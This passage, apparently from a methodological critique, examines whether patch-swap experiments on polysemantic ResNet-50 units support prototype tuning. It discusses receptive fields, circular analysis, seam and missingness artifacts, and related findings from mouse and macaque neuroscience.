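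The either-or unit does well on fine-grained control because its activation follows the strength of the patch step by step. It does badly on the one-cause-one-effect ideal because columns and foliage can both produce an activation of 8. Gupta and Kumar seem to mean selectivity rather than either of these.

A neuron's measured specificity also depends on the mix of donors. *Measuring causal specificity* shows that the specificity of a cause is not well defined without a probability distribution over the cause's possible states. If half the donors are columns and half are foliage, the preference unit's response carries 1 bit of information about the donor's cluster. If nine out of ten donors are columns, the same unit's response carries only 0.47 bits. Anyone who reports how specific a neuron is should also report how often each kind of patch was used.

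### Which claims a swap can support

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that researchers often make causal claims that go beyond their evidence. Most of their examples involve changing activations inside language models, but the reasoning also applies to changing patches in a photograph. They use computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causal questions and insist that evidence from one rung does not justify a claim on the next.

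Associations are on the lowest rung, such as the fact that columns are common among a neuron's top patches. Interventions are on the next rung. For example, pasting foliage over a column lowers the activation, on average, in the hosts tested. Counterfactuals are on the top rung and concern what would have happened in one particular case. Joshi and colleagues consider them largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. Patch swaps can still verify some counterfactuals, because a trained image network gives the same output whenever it receives the same pixels. An experimenter can find out how the neuron would have responded to this photograph with that patch pasted in by running the edited photograph. It is harder to find out how the neuron would have responded if foliage had really been growing there, since pasting also changes the edges and the lighting.

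Joshi and colleagues also ask researchers to state their estimand, the quantity that would answer the question if they could compute it exactly. For the rival claim, the estimand is the gap $\delta(n,h)$ between equally strong donors in the same host, not the average difference between aligned and non-aligned swaps. For the preference unit in a column host, the average difference is 3 but $\delta$ is zero. Both quantities come from interventions, but only $\delta$ bears on whether the cluster matters beyond the strength of the patch.

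Even a perfect measurement of $\delta$ would not distinguish between some explanations. Joshi and colleagues use the term "equivalence class" for hypotheses that the available interactions cannot tell apart. Their example is two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised, that look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet. Similarly, no number of swaps between columns and foliage will separate the either-or unit from the shared-feature unit. A patch with stripes but no columns or foliage, perhaps a striped shirt, would separate them, because the shared-feature unit would give it 8 and the either-or unit would give it 0.

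The evidence also falls short of the claim when researchers show that one thing is enough to change a result and then describe it as the only thing that could. Joshi and colleagues discuss this problem in activation patching, which replaces activations inside a model. If the replacement changes the model's behaviour, people are tempted to say they have found *the* mechanism, although others might have worked equally well. Describing a patch-swap result with the word "specifically" risks the same mistake.

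In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and judged that roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence supported. They attributed this to the field's unsettled vocabulary, not to unreliable findings. The figure depends on how they interpreted verbs such as "encodes", which some authors may use more loosely. Gupta and Kumar could avoid the problem by reporting that, in the hosts they tested, donors from the same cluster raised the activation more than donors from another cluster did.

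## Does the patch-swap result favour prototype tuning?

Donors from a host patch's own cluster raised the activation on average, and donors from the unit's other cluster lowered it. This looks like evidence for prototype tuning, but its strength depends largely on two things that Gupta and Kumar don't report: how much of the photograph each patch covered, and how strongly each donor had activated the unit in its own photograph.

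### When the donor fills the receptive field

Suppose the donor covers the unit's whole receptive field. After the swap, the only pixels that can affect the activation are the ones that produced the donor's native activation in the first place, so

$$R = N_{\text{donor}}, \qquad \Delta A = N_{\text{donor}} - N_{\text{host}}$$

As the previous section showed, the cluster can improve on the native activation only if the surroundings matter, and a full-size swap leaves no surroundings. This is true of any convolutional unit, however it is tuned, so a full-size swap can't provide evidence for or against prototype tuning.

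The image border creates a small exception. Convolutional networks pad the image with a margin of zeros, and *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* points out that the receptive field of a unit near the border includes some of this padding. A patch moved from the corner of one photograph to the middle of another may therefore produce a slightly different activation.

Taken literally, Gupta and Kumar's method is a swap of this kind, because they set the width of their crops to the receptive field size. In *Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2021) put the theoretical field of layer4 at 427 pixels for the ResNet-50 in the torchvision software library. (The figure of 483 pixels belongs to a slightly different TensorFlow version.) A 427-pixel field reaches 213 pixels to each side of its centre, so in a 224-pixel photograph nearly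 every position in the layer4 map depends on every pixel. The exceptions are the positions along two edges of the map, whose fields stop ten pixels short of the opposite side of the photograph.

A crop of that size would be the entire photograph plus a blank margin, so swapping the patch would mean replacing one photograph with another. Gupta and Kumar must have used a smaller crop, as the shuffled-position control implies.

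They may have meant the effective receptive field. Kim and colleagues measured it for this network by calculating how much a tiny change to each pixel would alter the average layer4 activation at the middle of the map. Averaged over many photographs of birds, the influence formed a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 65 pixels horizontally and 62 vertically. A bell curve has no edge, so the field's width depends on the cutoff. In their theory, Luo and colleagues use one standard deviation as the radius, which would make this field about 130 pixels wide. In their experiments, they count every pixel with more than about 4.5 percent of the central pixel's influence, which would make it over 300 pixels wide, again larger than the photograph.

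If the influence follows the fitted curve, a patch in the middle of the field accounts for about 18 percent of the influence within the photograph at 64 pixels, 57 percent at 128 pixels and 76 percent at 160 pixels. These figures are rough because they average over all channels and describe tiny changes, whereas a swap is a large change. But if a patch is small enough to move around the photograph, much of the unit's input would still come from the host.

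### What a smaller patch measures

A swap with a smaller patch measures how the patch and its surroundings combine. In the simplest case their contributions add up, so that the activation is $g(p) + h(s)$ for a patch $p$ and surroundings $s$. The surroundings then cancel out of the change:

$$\Delta A = g(p_{\text{donor}}) - g(p_{\text{host}})$$

A donor's native activation includes the contribution of its original surroundings, so the cluster can be informative simply because those surroundings differ between clusters. Suppose the buildings around columns contribute 3 and the greenery around foliage contributes 1. If a column patch and a foliage patch both have a native activation of 8, the patches themselves contribute 5 and 7. When each is pasted into the same host, the foliage produces an activation 2 higher, whether the host shows a courthouse or a park. The cluster does improve the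 prediction among equally strong donors, so the rival claim from the previous section is false of this unit. But the unit doesn't tend to respond more strongly when the donor matches the patch it replaces.

The effects of a patch and its surroundings probably don't simply add up in ResNet-50. *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (2019) tested several standard networks by replacing patches of a photograph with their average colour, first one at a time and then all together. If the patches don't interact, the separate changes in a class score should add up to the joint change. In VGG-16, an older network, they nearly did for patches more than 30 pixels apart. The interactions were larger in deeper and more accurate networks. The test measured class scores, not single units, but ResNet-50 computes each class score as a weighted sum of its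 average layer4 activations. A weighted sum adds no interactions of its own, so interactions in the scores imply interactions in at least some layer4 channels.

### Swaps within a cluster cancel out

Take three columns with native activations of 6, 8 and 10 and run every possible full-size swap between them. Putting the 8 in place of the 6 raises the activation by 2, and the reverse swap lowers it by 2. The other pairs cancel in the same way, so the average change over all six swaps is zero. For a cluster of $n$ patches,

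$$\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \neq j}\left(N_j - N_i\right) = 0$$

whatever the native activations are. The same goes for smaller patches if their contributions add up, with $g$ in place of $N$.

Gupta and Kumar's aligned swaps produced an average rise of 0.15. The prototype can't explain this rise, because the donor and host patches belonged to the same prototype, as when one column replaces another. Either the donors were stronger than the patches they replaced, or the surroundings or the act of pasting contributed to the rise.

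Unequal strength could easily result from the choice of hosts. With the three columns above, the average aligned change is +3 if the host is always the weakest column, zero if it is the middle one, and −3 if it is the strongest. The choice of donors could also cause it, because if an experimenter always used the strongest patch in the cluster as the donor, a full-size aligned swap could never lower the activation.

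An effect of the surroundings is harder to believe in. With $f(p,s)$ again standing for the response to patch $p$ in surroundings $s$, adding together the two opposite swaps between photographs 1 and 2 gives

$$\left[f(p_2,s_1) + f(p_1,s_2)\right] - \left[f(p_1,s_1) + f(p_2,s_2)\right]$$

For this sum to be positive, the two columns must activate the neuron more strongly in each other's photographs than in their own. That would be odd, since both made the top 50 because of the activation they produced in their own photographs. An artificial edge around the pasted patch is a more plausible source of extra activation.

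Differences in strength between clusters cancel only if the swaps run equally often in both directions. If the columns average 8 and the foliage averages 6, full-size swaps lower the activation by 2 in column hosts and raise it by 2 in foliage hosts. With seven column hosts for every three foliage hosts, the activation falls by 0.8 on average. Picking hosts for their high activations tends to produce this kind of imbalance, because the stronger cluster supplies more of the hosts. Gupta and Kumar don't report how many of their hosts came from each cluster.

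Together, these two effects can reproduce the published pattern. Suppose the columns have native activations of 8, 9 and 10, the foliage patches have 6 and 7, and the weakest column is the host. Swapping in the other columns then raises the activation by 1.5 on average, and swapping in the foliage patches lowers it by 1.5. Yet the response after each swap equals the donor's native activation, so the rival claim is true of this unit.

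Rubinov (2023), in *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience*, recommends testing proposed discoveries against benchmark models that contain what researchers already know. For patch swaps the obvious benchmark is $N_{\text{donor}} - N_{\text{host}}$, and anyone who has ranked the patches by activation already has both numbers. If this benchmark predicts the measured changes, the clusters add nothing to the prediction. If non-aligned donors produce smaller changes than the benchmark predicts in both directions, and aligned donors don't, the effect of the surroundings depends on the cluster.

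### Why did the other cluster lower the activation?

The non-aligned result is hard to reconcile with the claim that these units are polysemantic. Gupta and Kumar chose the units because their top patches fell into different groups, and they describe those groups as features that drive the unit. If channel 1680 responds to both columns and foliage, replacing a column with a foliage patch that activates it equally strongly should barely change its activation. *PURE* (2024), a method for splitting polysemantic neurons into simpler ones, treats such a neuron as two features superimposed, which also implies that swapping one for the other shouldn't lower the activation. But the activation fell, as it did for patches from unrelated neurons.

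The size of the fall matters a lot here. One could express it as the share of the effect that foliage retains:

$$\rho = \frac{A_{\text{non-aligned}} - A_{\text{random}}}{A_{\text{aligned}} - A_{\text{random}}}$$

Suppose column patches leave the activation at 8 and random patches leave it at 2. If foliage leaves it at 7, $\rho$ is 0.83, and the unit responds to both columns and foliage, but slightly more to columns. If foliage leaves it at 3, $\rho$ is 0.17, and it is hard to justify calling foliage the unit's second prototype, at least in photographs of buildings. A paper could report either result as a significant decrease.

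Two of the four toy units in the previous section responded less after non-aligned swaps. These were the context unit, which responds slightly more when patch and surroundings match, and the preference unit, if most hosts show columns. Neither unit would respond more after aligned swaps unless the donors were stronger than the hosts.

Gupta and Kumar's best defence is probably a stronger version of the context unit. Perhaps channel 1680 responds to a column as part of a building and to foliage as part of a garden, but not to foliage pasted onto the front of a courthouse. It would still be polysemantic, since two quite different scenes excite it. The "particular prototype" would be the one that suits the rest of the photograph, so activation should fall after a non-aligned swap. This is plausible for units whose receptive fields cover the entire picture. It would also be a real finding, because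 a unit that responded only to a feature common to both clusters, such as vertical stripes, would respond to the stripes regardless of what surrounded them.

If the surroundings are part of what the unit detects, however, its prototype is a kind of scene, and the average CLIP code of some cropped patches describes only part of it. The defence also predicts that columns will lower the activation in photographs of foliage, even when the columns are the stronger patches. If columns raise the activation instead, the preference unit is the better explanation.

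### Selecting on the outcome

The hosts probably came from each unit's top 50. If so, Gupta and Kumar chose each host because its activation was high, then measured the change from that same activation.

Neuroscientists call this kind of problem circular analysis or "double dipping". Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009), in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, define double dipping as using the same data to select what to analyse and then to analyse it. They demonstrated the danger with simulated brain scans in which one region was equally active in conditions A and B and inactive in C and D, with random noise added. They located the region by finding places more active in A than in D, then used the same data to compare A with B. Activity in A and B did not truly differ, but the test showed significantly more activity in A in 20 of 100 simulations, when it should have done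 so in about five. This happened because places where noise had raised activity in A were more likely to be selected.

Kriegeskorte and colleagues checked the 134 brain-imaging papers that five leading journals published in 2008 and found at least one analysis of this kind in 57 of them. They did not think that all 57 papers were wrong in their main claims, because some of the distortions may have been small or irrelevant to those claims.

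Selecting extreme values also leads to regression to the mean. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* traces the idea to Francis Galton, who found that tall parents have, on average, children shorter than themselves. Extreme measurements are usually partly due to luck, which doesn't carry over to the next measurement.

ResNet-50 gives the same activation each time it runs on the same photograph, so the element of chance here is how well a patch happens to fit its surroundings. Suppose every patch has a strength of 6, and the fit adds 2, adds nothing or subtracts 2, each equally often. The activations are then 8, 6 and 4, and the top patches are all 8s. If one top patch is pasted over another, the donor is just as strong as the patch it replaces, but its fit with the new surroundings is equally likely to add 2, add nothing or subtract 2. The activation after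 a swap therefore averages 6, a drop of 2, and no swap can raise it above 8.

A fall in activation after a swap is weak evidence about prototypes, because selection alone would produce one. Makin and Orban de Xivry (2019), in *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, describe a similar mistake in recordings from brain cells. Researchers find no overall effect of a manipulation, so they divide the cells by their initial firing rates. The quiet cells then seem to have become more active and the busy cells less active, but noise alone can produce this pattern.

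Comparing aligned with non-aligned donors removes some of this problem. If both conditions used the same hosts, the expected fall from selecting those hosts is the same in both and cancels when they are compared. Regression to the mean in this simple form can therefore explain why foliage and random patches lowered the activation, but not why activations were higher with columns. It also makes the rise in the aligned condition more surprising, because activations there were expected to fall too.

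The difference can still be biased if one cluster depends more on its surroundings than the other. Suppose a patch's activation is its strength plus its fit with the surroundings, where columns have a strength of 7 and a fit of plus or minus 1, and foliage has a strength of 5 and a fit of plus or minus 3. The top patches in both clusters then have a native activation of 8, but in new surroundings the columns average 7 and the foliage averages 5. In column hosts, aligned donors lower the activation by 1 and non-aligned donors lower it by 3, which an experimenter might mistake for prototype tuning. In foliage hosts, the aligned donors lower it more. Kriegeskorte and colleagues describe a statistical counterpart, in which selecting places with high combined activity in conditions A and B can bias a comparison of the two if the experiment has less data for one of them.

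Their remedy is independent data, which for a network has to mean different photographs. An experimenter could paste each donor patch into several photographs chosen without regard to the unit's activation, use the average response as the measure of the donor's strength, and then run the swap test in a different set of photographs.

The choice of units is less of a worry here. Gupta and Kumar picked them by their Polysemanticity Index, which doesn't include swap outcomes, so a unit can't get a high score by responding well to aligned donors. The choice does limit how far the result applies to other units.

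### What ten units can support

Ten units are about half a percent of the 2,048 in layer4, and they came from the top of the ranking. *PURE* also split the top images for each of ResNet-50's 2,048 units into two clusters in CLIP's embedding space. For most units, the split made the images within a group more alike, but the improvement was large for only a few hundred. Results from ten top-ranked units are therefore weak evidence about the typical unit.

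Results from ten units could support fairly strong conclusions about high-scoring units. If aligned donors beat non-aligned donors in all ten, the probability of all ten agreeing by chance, in either direction, would be 1 in 512. And if the ten were a random sample of high-scoring units, we could be 95 percent confident that at least 74 percent of such units behave this way. But the published average over the ten supports neither conclusion, and the units may well have differed a lot. In occlusion experiments by Zimmermann and colleagues, the difference in activation between two covered versions of a photograph varied widely, even though all the photographs used strongly activated the unit.

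Running more swaps on the same ten units helps less than it seems to. Swaps within a unit resemble each other, and treating them as independent is a mistake known as pseudoreplication. Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, went through one issue of *Nature Neuroscience* and found it in 12 percent of the papers. He suspected it in another 36 percent that gave too little information to be certain. The standard formula for the effective number of independent observations is

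$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{km}{1 + (m-1)r}$$

for $k$ units with $m$ swaps each, where $r$ is the correlation between swaps in the same unit. With ten units, 100 swaps each and a correlation of 0.5, a thousand swaps are worth about 20 independent ones. Makin and Orban de Xivry suggest either averaging the observations within each subject (here, each unit) or fitting a mixed-effects model, which estimates the variation within and between subjects separately.

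Gupta and Kumar also compared the aligned condition with four controls. Running four tests increases the chance of at least one false positive, but this is a minor issue because their argument depends on all four differences being real, and they report that all four were significant.

A more serious gap is the lack of an untrained network for comparison. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends running the same interpretability method on a network with random weights, to see how much of the finding appears without training. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. Standard analyses that didn't correct for the number of tests found brain activity that seemed to track the emotions in the pictures.

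Patches in one CLIP cluster often share colours and textures, so an aligned donor may alter the picture less than a non-aligned one. Even a randomly weighted unit might therefore lose less activation when one column replaces another than when foliage replaces it. Gupta and Kumar compared their index with randomised scores, but they don't report swaps in a randomised network, which would be worth doing.

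The choice of photographs also limits the conclusion. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) found that the sentences that most activated one neuron in a language model suggested different meanings depending on which collection of text they came from. The clusters for channel 1680 come from Tiny-ImageNet, and another set of photographs might have produced clusters of something else.

### What the swaps establish

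The experiment shows that these units' activation depends on what is at the peak location. Gupta and Kumar changed the image and measured the result, which is better evidence than a gallery of top patches. Activation rose in the aligned condition but not when they changed other parts of the photograph, so the rise isn't a general reaction to editing. Patches from unrelated neurons didn't produce the rise either, so the units are selective to some extent.

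The swaps also show that a unit's top patches are not interchangeable. A patch can excite a unit strongly in one photograph but, when pasted into another, excite it less than the original patch did. If Gupta and Kumar mean only this by "not just sensitive to any high-activating feature", they are right. But two columns of the same prototype, with native activations of 10 and 6, aren't interchangeable either.

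## Could the patch's surroundings or edges produce the result?

Replacing a column with foliage also interrupts lines and colours at the edge of the new patch, and the patch may not belong in the surrounding scene. Either change could lower a unit's activation, and both are usually smaller when donor and host come from the same cluster. Gupta and Kumar's aligned donors may therefore have produced stronger activations because they fitted the host images better, not because the units are tuned to their prototype.

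### Seams around the patch

When one stone column replaces another, the new patch will often border similar stone or sky, while foliage in the same place leaves a green square on a grey façade. *Semantically-Guided Domain Randomization for Industrial Object Detection in Low-Image-Budget Regimes* (2026) lists the usual flaws in pasted images: light from the wrong direction, inconsistent shadows, jumps in colour, and wrong scale or perspective.

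The either-or unit from the earlier toy examples has an activation of 8 for a column or for foliage. If a mild seam lowers that activation by 1 and a stark seam lowers it by 3, then aligned donors lower it by 1 and non-aligned donors by 3, whether the host shows a column or foliage. The activation is therefore 2 higher with aligned donors, even though the unit responds equally to columns and foliage. The margin is the same for the context unit, which does respond to the match between a patch and its surroundings. Swapping in both directions would reveal a unit that simply prefers columns, but it can't distinguish a seam effect from a context effect.

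The seam around a pasted patch might also raise the activation. Channel 1680 responds to upright, column-like structures, and the left and right edges of a square patch are upright lines. The enlarged Tiny-ImageNet photographs lack fine detail, so if Gupta and Kumar pasted the patches after enlarging, an unblended seam could be the sharpest line in the picture.

Networks can detect the seams around pasted objects. In *Cut, Paste and Learn*, Dwibedi, Misra and Hebert (2017) cut household products out of photographs, pasted them into indoor scenes and trained an object detector on the composite images. They then tested it on real kitchens and scored it out of 100 for finding the right objects in the right places. The detector scored 65.9 after training on unblended images and 68.9 when they had blurred the borders. It scored 73.7 when the training set included several versions of each scene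 that differed only in the blending, so that seams no longer helped it find the products. They concluded that the detector had otherwise been learning to spot seams instead of products. Training on ordinary photographs didn't reward ResNet-50 for detecting seams, but it didn't teach the network to ignore them either.

### What blanked regions do to ResNet-50

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) give more direct evidence about ResNet-50 in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*. They blacked out 16-pixel-wide squares of ImageNet photographs and watched the network's predictions. The predictions soon changed even when the least relevant squares were blacked out first, which suggests that the black squares did more than remove information. With a quarter of the image black, the new predictions mostly had nothing to do with the photograph. With half of it black, they shifted towards a few classes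 such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton", so the network seemed to be classifying the pattern of black squares.

Jain and colleagues call this missingness bias. They found much less of it in a vision transformer, a network that treats an image as separate squares and so can leave some out altogether. Retraining ResNet-50 on images with half the squares blacked out also reduced the bias.

ResNet-50 computes its class scores from layer4, so the black squares must have changed some layer4 channels for reasons unrelated to what they hid. A single pasted patch is a much milder edit than a chequerboard of black squares, so its effect on any one channel could be small, but we can't assume it is zero.

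The problem persists in newer work. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, describe a transformer that correctly found a tumour in a brain scan but switched to "healthy" when they masked irrelevant areas and left the tumour visible. They reduced the bias with a linear adjustment of the class scores, trained to make predictions on masked scans match those on the originals. Because this correction takes little compute and still works, they take the bias to be often superficial. But their method doesn't transfer easily to patch swaps. It requires a known right answer, and nobody knows the right activation for a courthouse with foliage pasted on it. It also adjusts only the final scores and leaves the underlying activations unchanged.

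### States that the network never normally reaches

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, raise the same worry about interventions in general. They mostly study edits to a network's internal activations. They begin with an example in which a network's natural states fill a disc of radius $r$, and each state has two coordinates. Taking the first coordinate from the state at the far right, $(r,0)$, and the second from the state at the top, $(0,r)$, gives $(r,r)$. This lies $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre, well outside the disc, so it isn't a natural state even though both of its sources are. They prove that enough swaps of this kind will produce a state outside the natural region unless that region is a box lined up with the axes, in which every combination is already natural. The set of natural photographs isn't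 like such a box, since columns usually come with buildings and foliage usually doesn't grow out of a façade.

An edit that leaves the natural region is sometimes harmless, because the difference may not affect later layers. It is dangerous when it switches on a "hidden pathway", a part of the network that natural inputs leave inactive. Grant and colleagues build a small example with three hidden units whose activations add up to a score for class A. Natural examples of class A score 0.25 or 0.5 through the first two units, and natural examples of class B score zero. Adding the average difference between the classes to one of the class B examples raises its score to 0.5, entirely through the third unit, which no natural example activates. Judged by the score alone, the edit would look like a successful test of what makes something an A.

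Their remedy is an extra training objective, the counterfactual latent loss, for methods that learn which internal directions to edit:

$$\mathcal{L}_{CL} = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \hat h - h_{CL}\rVert^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\cos(\hat h, h_{CL})$$

Here $\hat h$ is the edited state and $h_{CL}$ is the average of natural states that already have the properties the edit was meant to produce. The loss is low when the two are close and point in the same direction. On an artificial task, training on a version of this loss instead of on the network's behaviour cut the distance between edited and natural states from 0.032 to 0.007, and the edits still worked more than 99 percent of the time. Grant and colleagues stress that smaller distances don't rule out hidden pathways, and that they have no general way to tell harmful divergence from harmless.

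A patch swap involves no training, but the activations it produces can still be compared with natural ones. For foliage on a courthouse, an experimenter could measure how far the layer3 activations of each edited image lie from those of photographs of buildings with ivy. If non-aligned swaps produce activations much further from these than aligned swaps do, part of the fall in channel 1680's activation may be a response to the image looking unnatural.

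### When the unit needs the surroundings

Alternatively, the unit may respond to a patch and its surroundings together. Whole classifiers certainly use surroundings. *Noise or Signal* (2020) pasted objects onto backgrounds from either the same broad class or a random one. Both sets of images contain seams, so comparing them should cancel most of the effect of pasting. In ten comparisons, accuracy was between 6 and 22 percentage points lower with random backgrounds. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) uses the same kinds of image but keeps the object's pixels, position and size identical within each pair, so only the background changes.

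Edge effects probably don't cancel completely. A ship from one photograph blends into another sea better than into a forest, so same-class backgrounds should tend to produce milder seams as well as provide a more suitable scene. Aligned and non-aligned donors differ in the same way.

### What the two position controls rule out

Gupta and Kumar's shuffled-position and ablate-elsewhere controls, which edited the photograph away from the peak, make it unlikely that just any seam would have raised the activation. But both leave the peak patch and its natural border untouched, so they don't show what a seam right around the peak does. Distance matters because, by the bell curve that Kim and colleagues fitted to this network, a pixel 32 pixels from the centre of the receptive field has about 89 percent of the central pixel's influence, and one 100 pixels away has about 31 percent. The controls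 also leave the original patch in its original scene, so they don't test whether the unit needs the two together.

The random condition places a seam around the peak, and the activation fell in that condition, so seams don't raise the activation enough to make up for losing the original patch. They could still have contributed to the small rise with aligned donors, where one column replaced another and there was little loss to make up for. If seams instead lower the activation, they would have lowered it more with random and non-aligned donors than with aligned ones.

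### Varying the patch and the surroundings separately

A one-way swap keeps the host and changes the patch. A factorial design tries every patch in every setting, which allows an experimenter to calculate an interaction, the amount by which the effect of the patch depends on the setting. With $f(p,s)$ for the response to patch $p$ in surroundings $s$,

$$I = \left[f(\text{column},\text{building}) - f(\text{foliage},\text{building})\right] - \left[f(\text{column},\text{garden}) - f(\text{foliage},\text{garden})\right]$$

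Within column hosts, foliage lowers the context unit's activation by 2 and the preference unit's by 3. But the interaction is $(8-6)-(6-8)=4$ for the context unit and $(8-5)-(8-5)=0$ for the preference unit. The either-or unit with seam penalties of 1 and 3 also has an interaction of $(7-5)-(5-7)=4$. A large interaction could therefore come from context or from seams, but an interaction near zero is evidence against both, unless their effects cancel.

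### Half a receptive field at a time in mice

In *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) tested separate parts of real neurons' receptive fields. They showed awake mice 5,100 photographs while recording thousands of cells in primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to process images. They then trained a network, a "digital twin", to predict each cell's responses, which let them test far more images than they could show a mouse.

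For each cell they first generated the most exciting input, the image with the highest predicted response. They then generated 20 *varied exciting inputs*, which differ from one another as much as possible while still exciting the cell. The procedure minimises

$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max\left(0.85 - \frac{r_i}{r_{\text{MEI}}},\,0\right) - \lambda \min_{i \neq j} d(I_i, I_j)$$

where $r_i$ is the predicted response to image $I_i$, $r_{\text{MEI}}$ is the response to the most exciting input, $d$ is the distance between two images in pixels and $\lambda$ sets how much variety counts. The first term penalises any image that falls short of 85 percent of the maximum, and the second pushes the two most similar images apart. When Ding and colleagues showed these images to the same mice, the cells gave 75 percent of their response to the most exciting input, a little less than predicted.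 Random distortions that stayed closer to the most exciting input drew only 55 percent as much response as the varied inputs did, so the variety followed particular directions that the cell tolerates.

In many cells, one part of the receptive field required a fixed pattern, while any crop of a particular texture worked in the other. Images that combined the fixed pattern with random crops of the texture produced 86 percent of the response to the varied inputs, compared with 31 percent when the texture filled the whole field. Ding and colleagues then changed each part separately, by masking it or filling it with foreign content.

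| Part changed | Response left after masking | Response left with foreign content |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed pattern | 74% | 55% |
| Variable texture | 33% | 74% |

The foreign content was a random crop of a photograph in the fixed part and another cell's preferred texture in the variable part. The two columns have different baselines. Masking started from the most exciting input, while the foreign content went into the pattern-plus-texture images, which produced only roughly $0.75 \times 0.86 = 65$ percent of the response to the most exciting input. Measured against the response to the most exciting input, the response was about 35 percent with foreign content in the fixed part and 48 percent with it in the variable part. So the wrong pattern in the fixed part seems to have reduced the response much more than no pattern did (to 35 percent, against 74), while the wrong texture reduced it somewhat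 less than no texture did (to 48 percent, against 33). This conversion combines averages from different groups of cells, so the smaller difference may not mean much.

If foliage lowers channel 1680's activation, it may be suppressing the unit or merely failing to excite it. A one-way swap can't distinguish between the two. That requires a condition that removes the peak patch without putting another patch in its place, and none of Gupta and Kumar's five conditions does this.

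Ding and colleagues describe both parts as necessary for high activation, but this doesn't mean that the cells need them in combination. Masking the fixed part leaves 74 percent of the full response, and masking the texture leaves 33 percent. If the two contributions simply added up, these figures would total 100 plus whatever percentage remains when both parts are masked. They total 107, which is close to what addition would give. The figures are approximate because the masks left some of the masked part visible, and Ding and colleagues acknowledge that their model ignores interactions between the two parts.

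### Recombined faces in monkeys

Waidmann, Koyano and colleagues (2022) measured interactions directly in *Local features drive identity responses in macaque anterior face patches*. They recorded from two areas of the macaque temporal lobe that respond strongly to faces, where many researchers expected cells to respond to whole faces or to the arrangement of features.

They cut photographs of ten monkeys into eyes, mouth, outer face and body, and added ten background scenes. Combining all ten pairs of eyes with all ten mouths gave 100 faces. They did the same for inner and outer faces, heads and bodies, and monkeys and scenes. Including the parts on their own, and with every image at three sizes, the set came to 1,350 images. They recorded each cell's response to every image at least ten times. This took one to two weeks, so they used fine wire electrodes that can record from the same cell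 for that long.

A two-way analysis of variance then split each cell's response to eyes $i$ and mouth $j$ into

$$y_{ij} = \mu + a_i + b_j + (ab)_{ij} + \text{noise}$$

where $\mu$ is the average, $a_i$ is the effect of the eyes, $b_j$ is the effect of the mouth and $(ab)_{ij}$ is the interaction. In one typical cell, the eyes explained 38 percent of the variance, the mouth 2 percent and the interaction no more than 2 percent. Another responded only to images containing one particular monkey's mouth, and there the mouth explained 47 percent and the interaction 1 percent. Interactions were small across the 208 face-selective cells.

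Waidmann and colleagues blended the parts with half-transparent margins, and the small interactions suggest that any remaining seams had little effect. The results also make it hard to argue that most of these cells need a particular combination of features. But a cell that needs a mouth below the eyes, and responds equally to anyone's, would also show no interaction. Showing the parts alone helps test for this. Cells that preferred eyes responded about as well to isolated parts as to combinations, while cells that preferred mouths or outer faces responded slightly better to some combinations.

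In a follow-up, they transplanted the ten pairs of eyes into five entirely different monkeys and scenes. The eyes dominated the responses of 24 of the 36 cells, even though they filled as little as 0.3 percent of the picture. The context dominated in three cells, and the interaction between eyes and context dominated in nine, a quarter of this small sample. An average over all 36 cells would have hidden those nine.

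### Controls for the edges

The obvious first step is to blend the border, but each blending method has side effects. Blurring shrinks the intact part of the patch. Poisson blending adjusts the colours inside the patch to match the surroundings, which may change the feature under test. Dwibedi and colleagues' detector did worse after training on Poisson blends alone (58.4) than on unblended images. Repeating the swap with several methods is safer. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) tests seven border treatments on a manipulation that had cut one detector's accuracy from 94 to 55 percent. Detection scores stayed between 0.53 and 0.62 with all seven, so sharp edges weren't the cause.

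Another standard control is to re-insert the host's own patch after resizing and blending it in the same way as a donor patch. Without those steps, pasting it back into the same place would reproduce the original photograph, so the activation couldn't change. To test the seam itself, an experimenter could keep the host's column and replace only a thin ring around it with the outer edge of a foliage patch. If the activation falls almost as far as it does after a full foliage swap, the seam causes most of the drop.

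Donors should also match in colour and contrast. For each swap one can measure the mismatch along the border,

$$M = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x \in B}\lVert d(x) - h(x)\rVert^2$$

where $B$ is the ring of pixels just inside the border, and $d(x)$ and $h(x)$ are the donor's and host's colours at pixel $x$. Aligned and non-aligned donors with equal $M$ make equally abrupt seams, at least in colour. Grey columns and green leaves may seldom match, in which case converting everything to greyscale and equalising brightness and contrast would help. Ding and colleagues gave all their generated images the same average brightness and contrast. Any such adjustment can alter how strongly a patch excites the unit, so the native activations would need measuring again afterwards.

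Showing patches without a scene would test whether the unit's response depends on the scene. Because ResNet-50 reacts to blank regions, one background isn't enough. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) places cut-out objects on plain black, plain white and random noise in which coarse patterns are stronger than fine ones. If a unit responds to an isolated column on all three backgrounds, its response doesn't depend on the surrounding building.

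With these controls in place, a ten-by-ten design like the one for the monkeys' faces would be easy to run on channel 1680, using five column photographs and five foliage photographs as both donors and hosts. The responses have no noise, so each of the 100 combinations needs only one run. Jain and colleagues timed the network at about 0.04 seconds for 128 images on a single graphics card, so the runs for all ten of Gupta and Kumar's units would take less than a second.

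## Are the clusters in the neuron, or in the encoder that sorted the patches?

Whether a donor patch counts as aligned depends on its K-means cluster, and K-means grouped the patches by their CLIP codes. ResNet-50 was used to choose the 50 patches but not to divide them into clusters. If channel 1680 doesn't distinguish between the clusters, the aligned and non-aligned conditions differ only in how similar the donor's CLIP code is to the host's.

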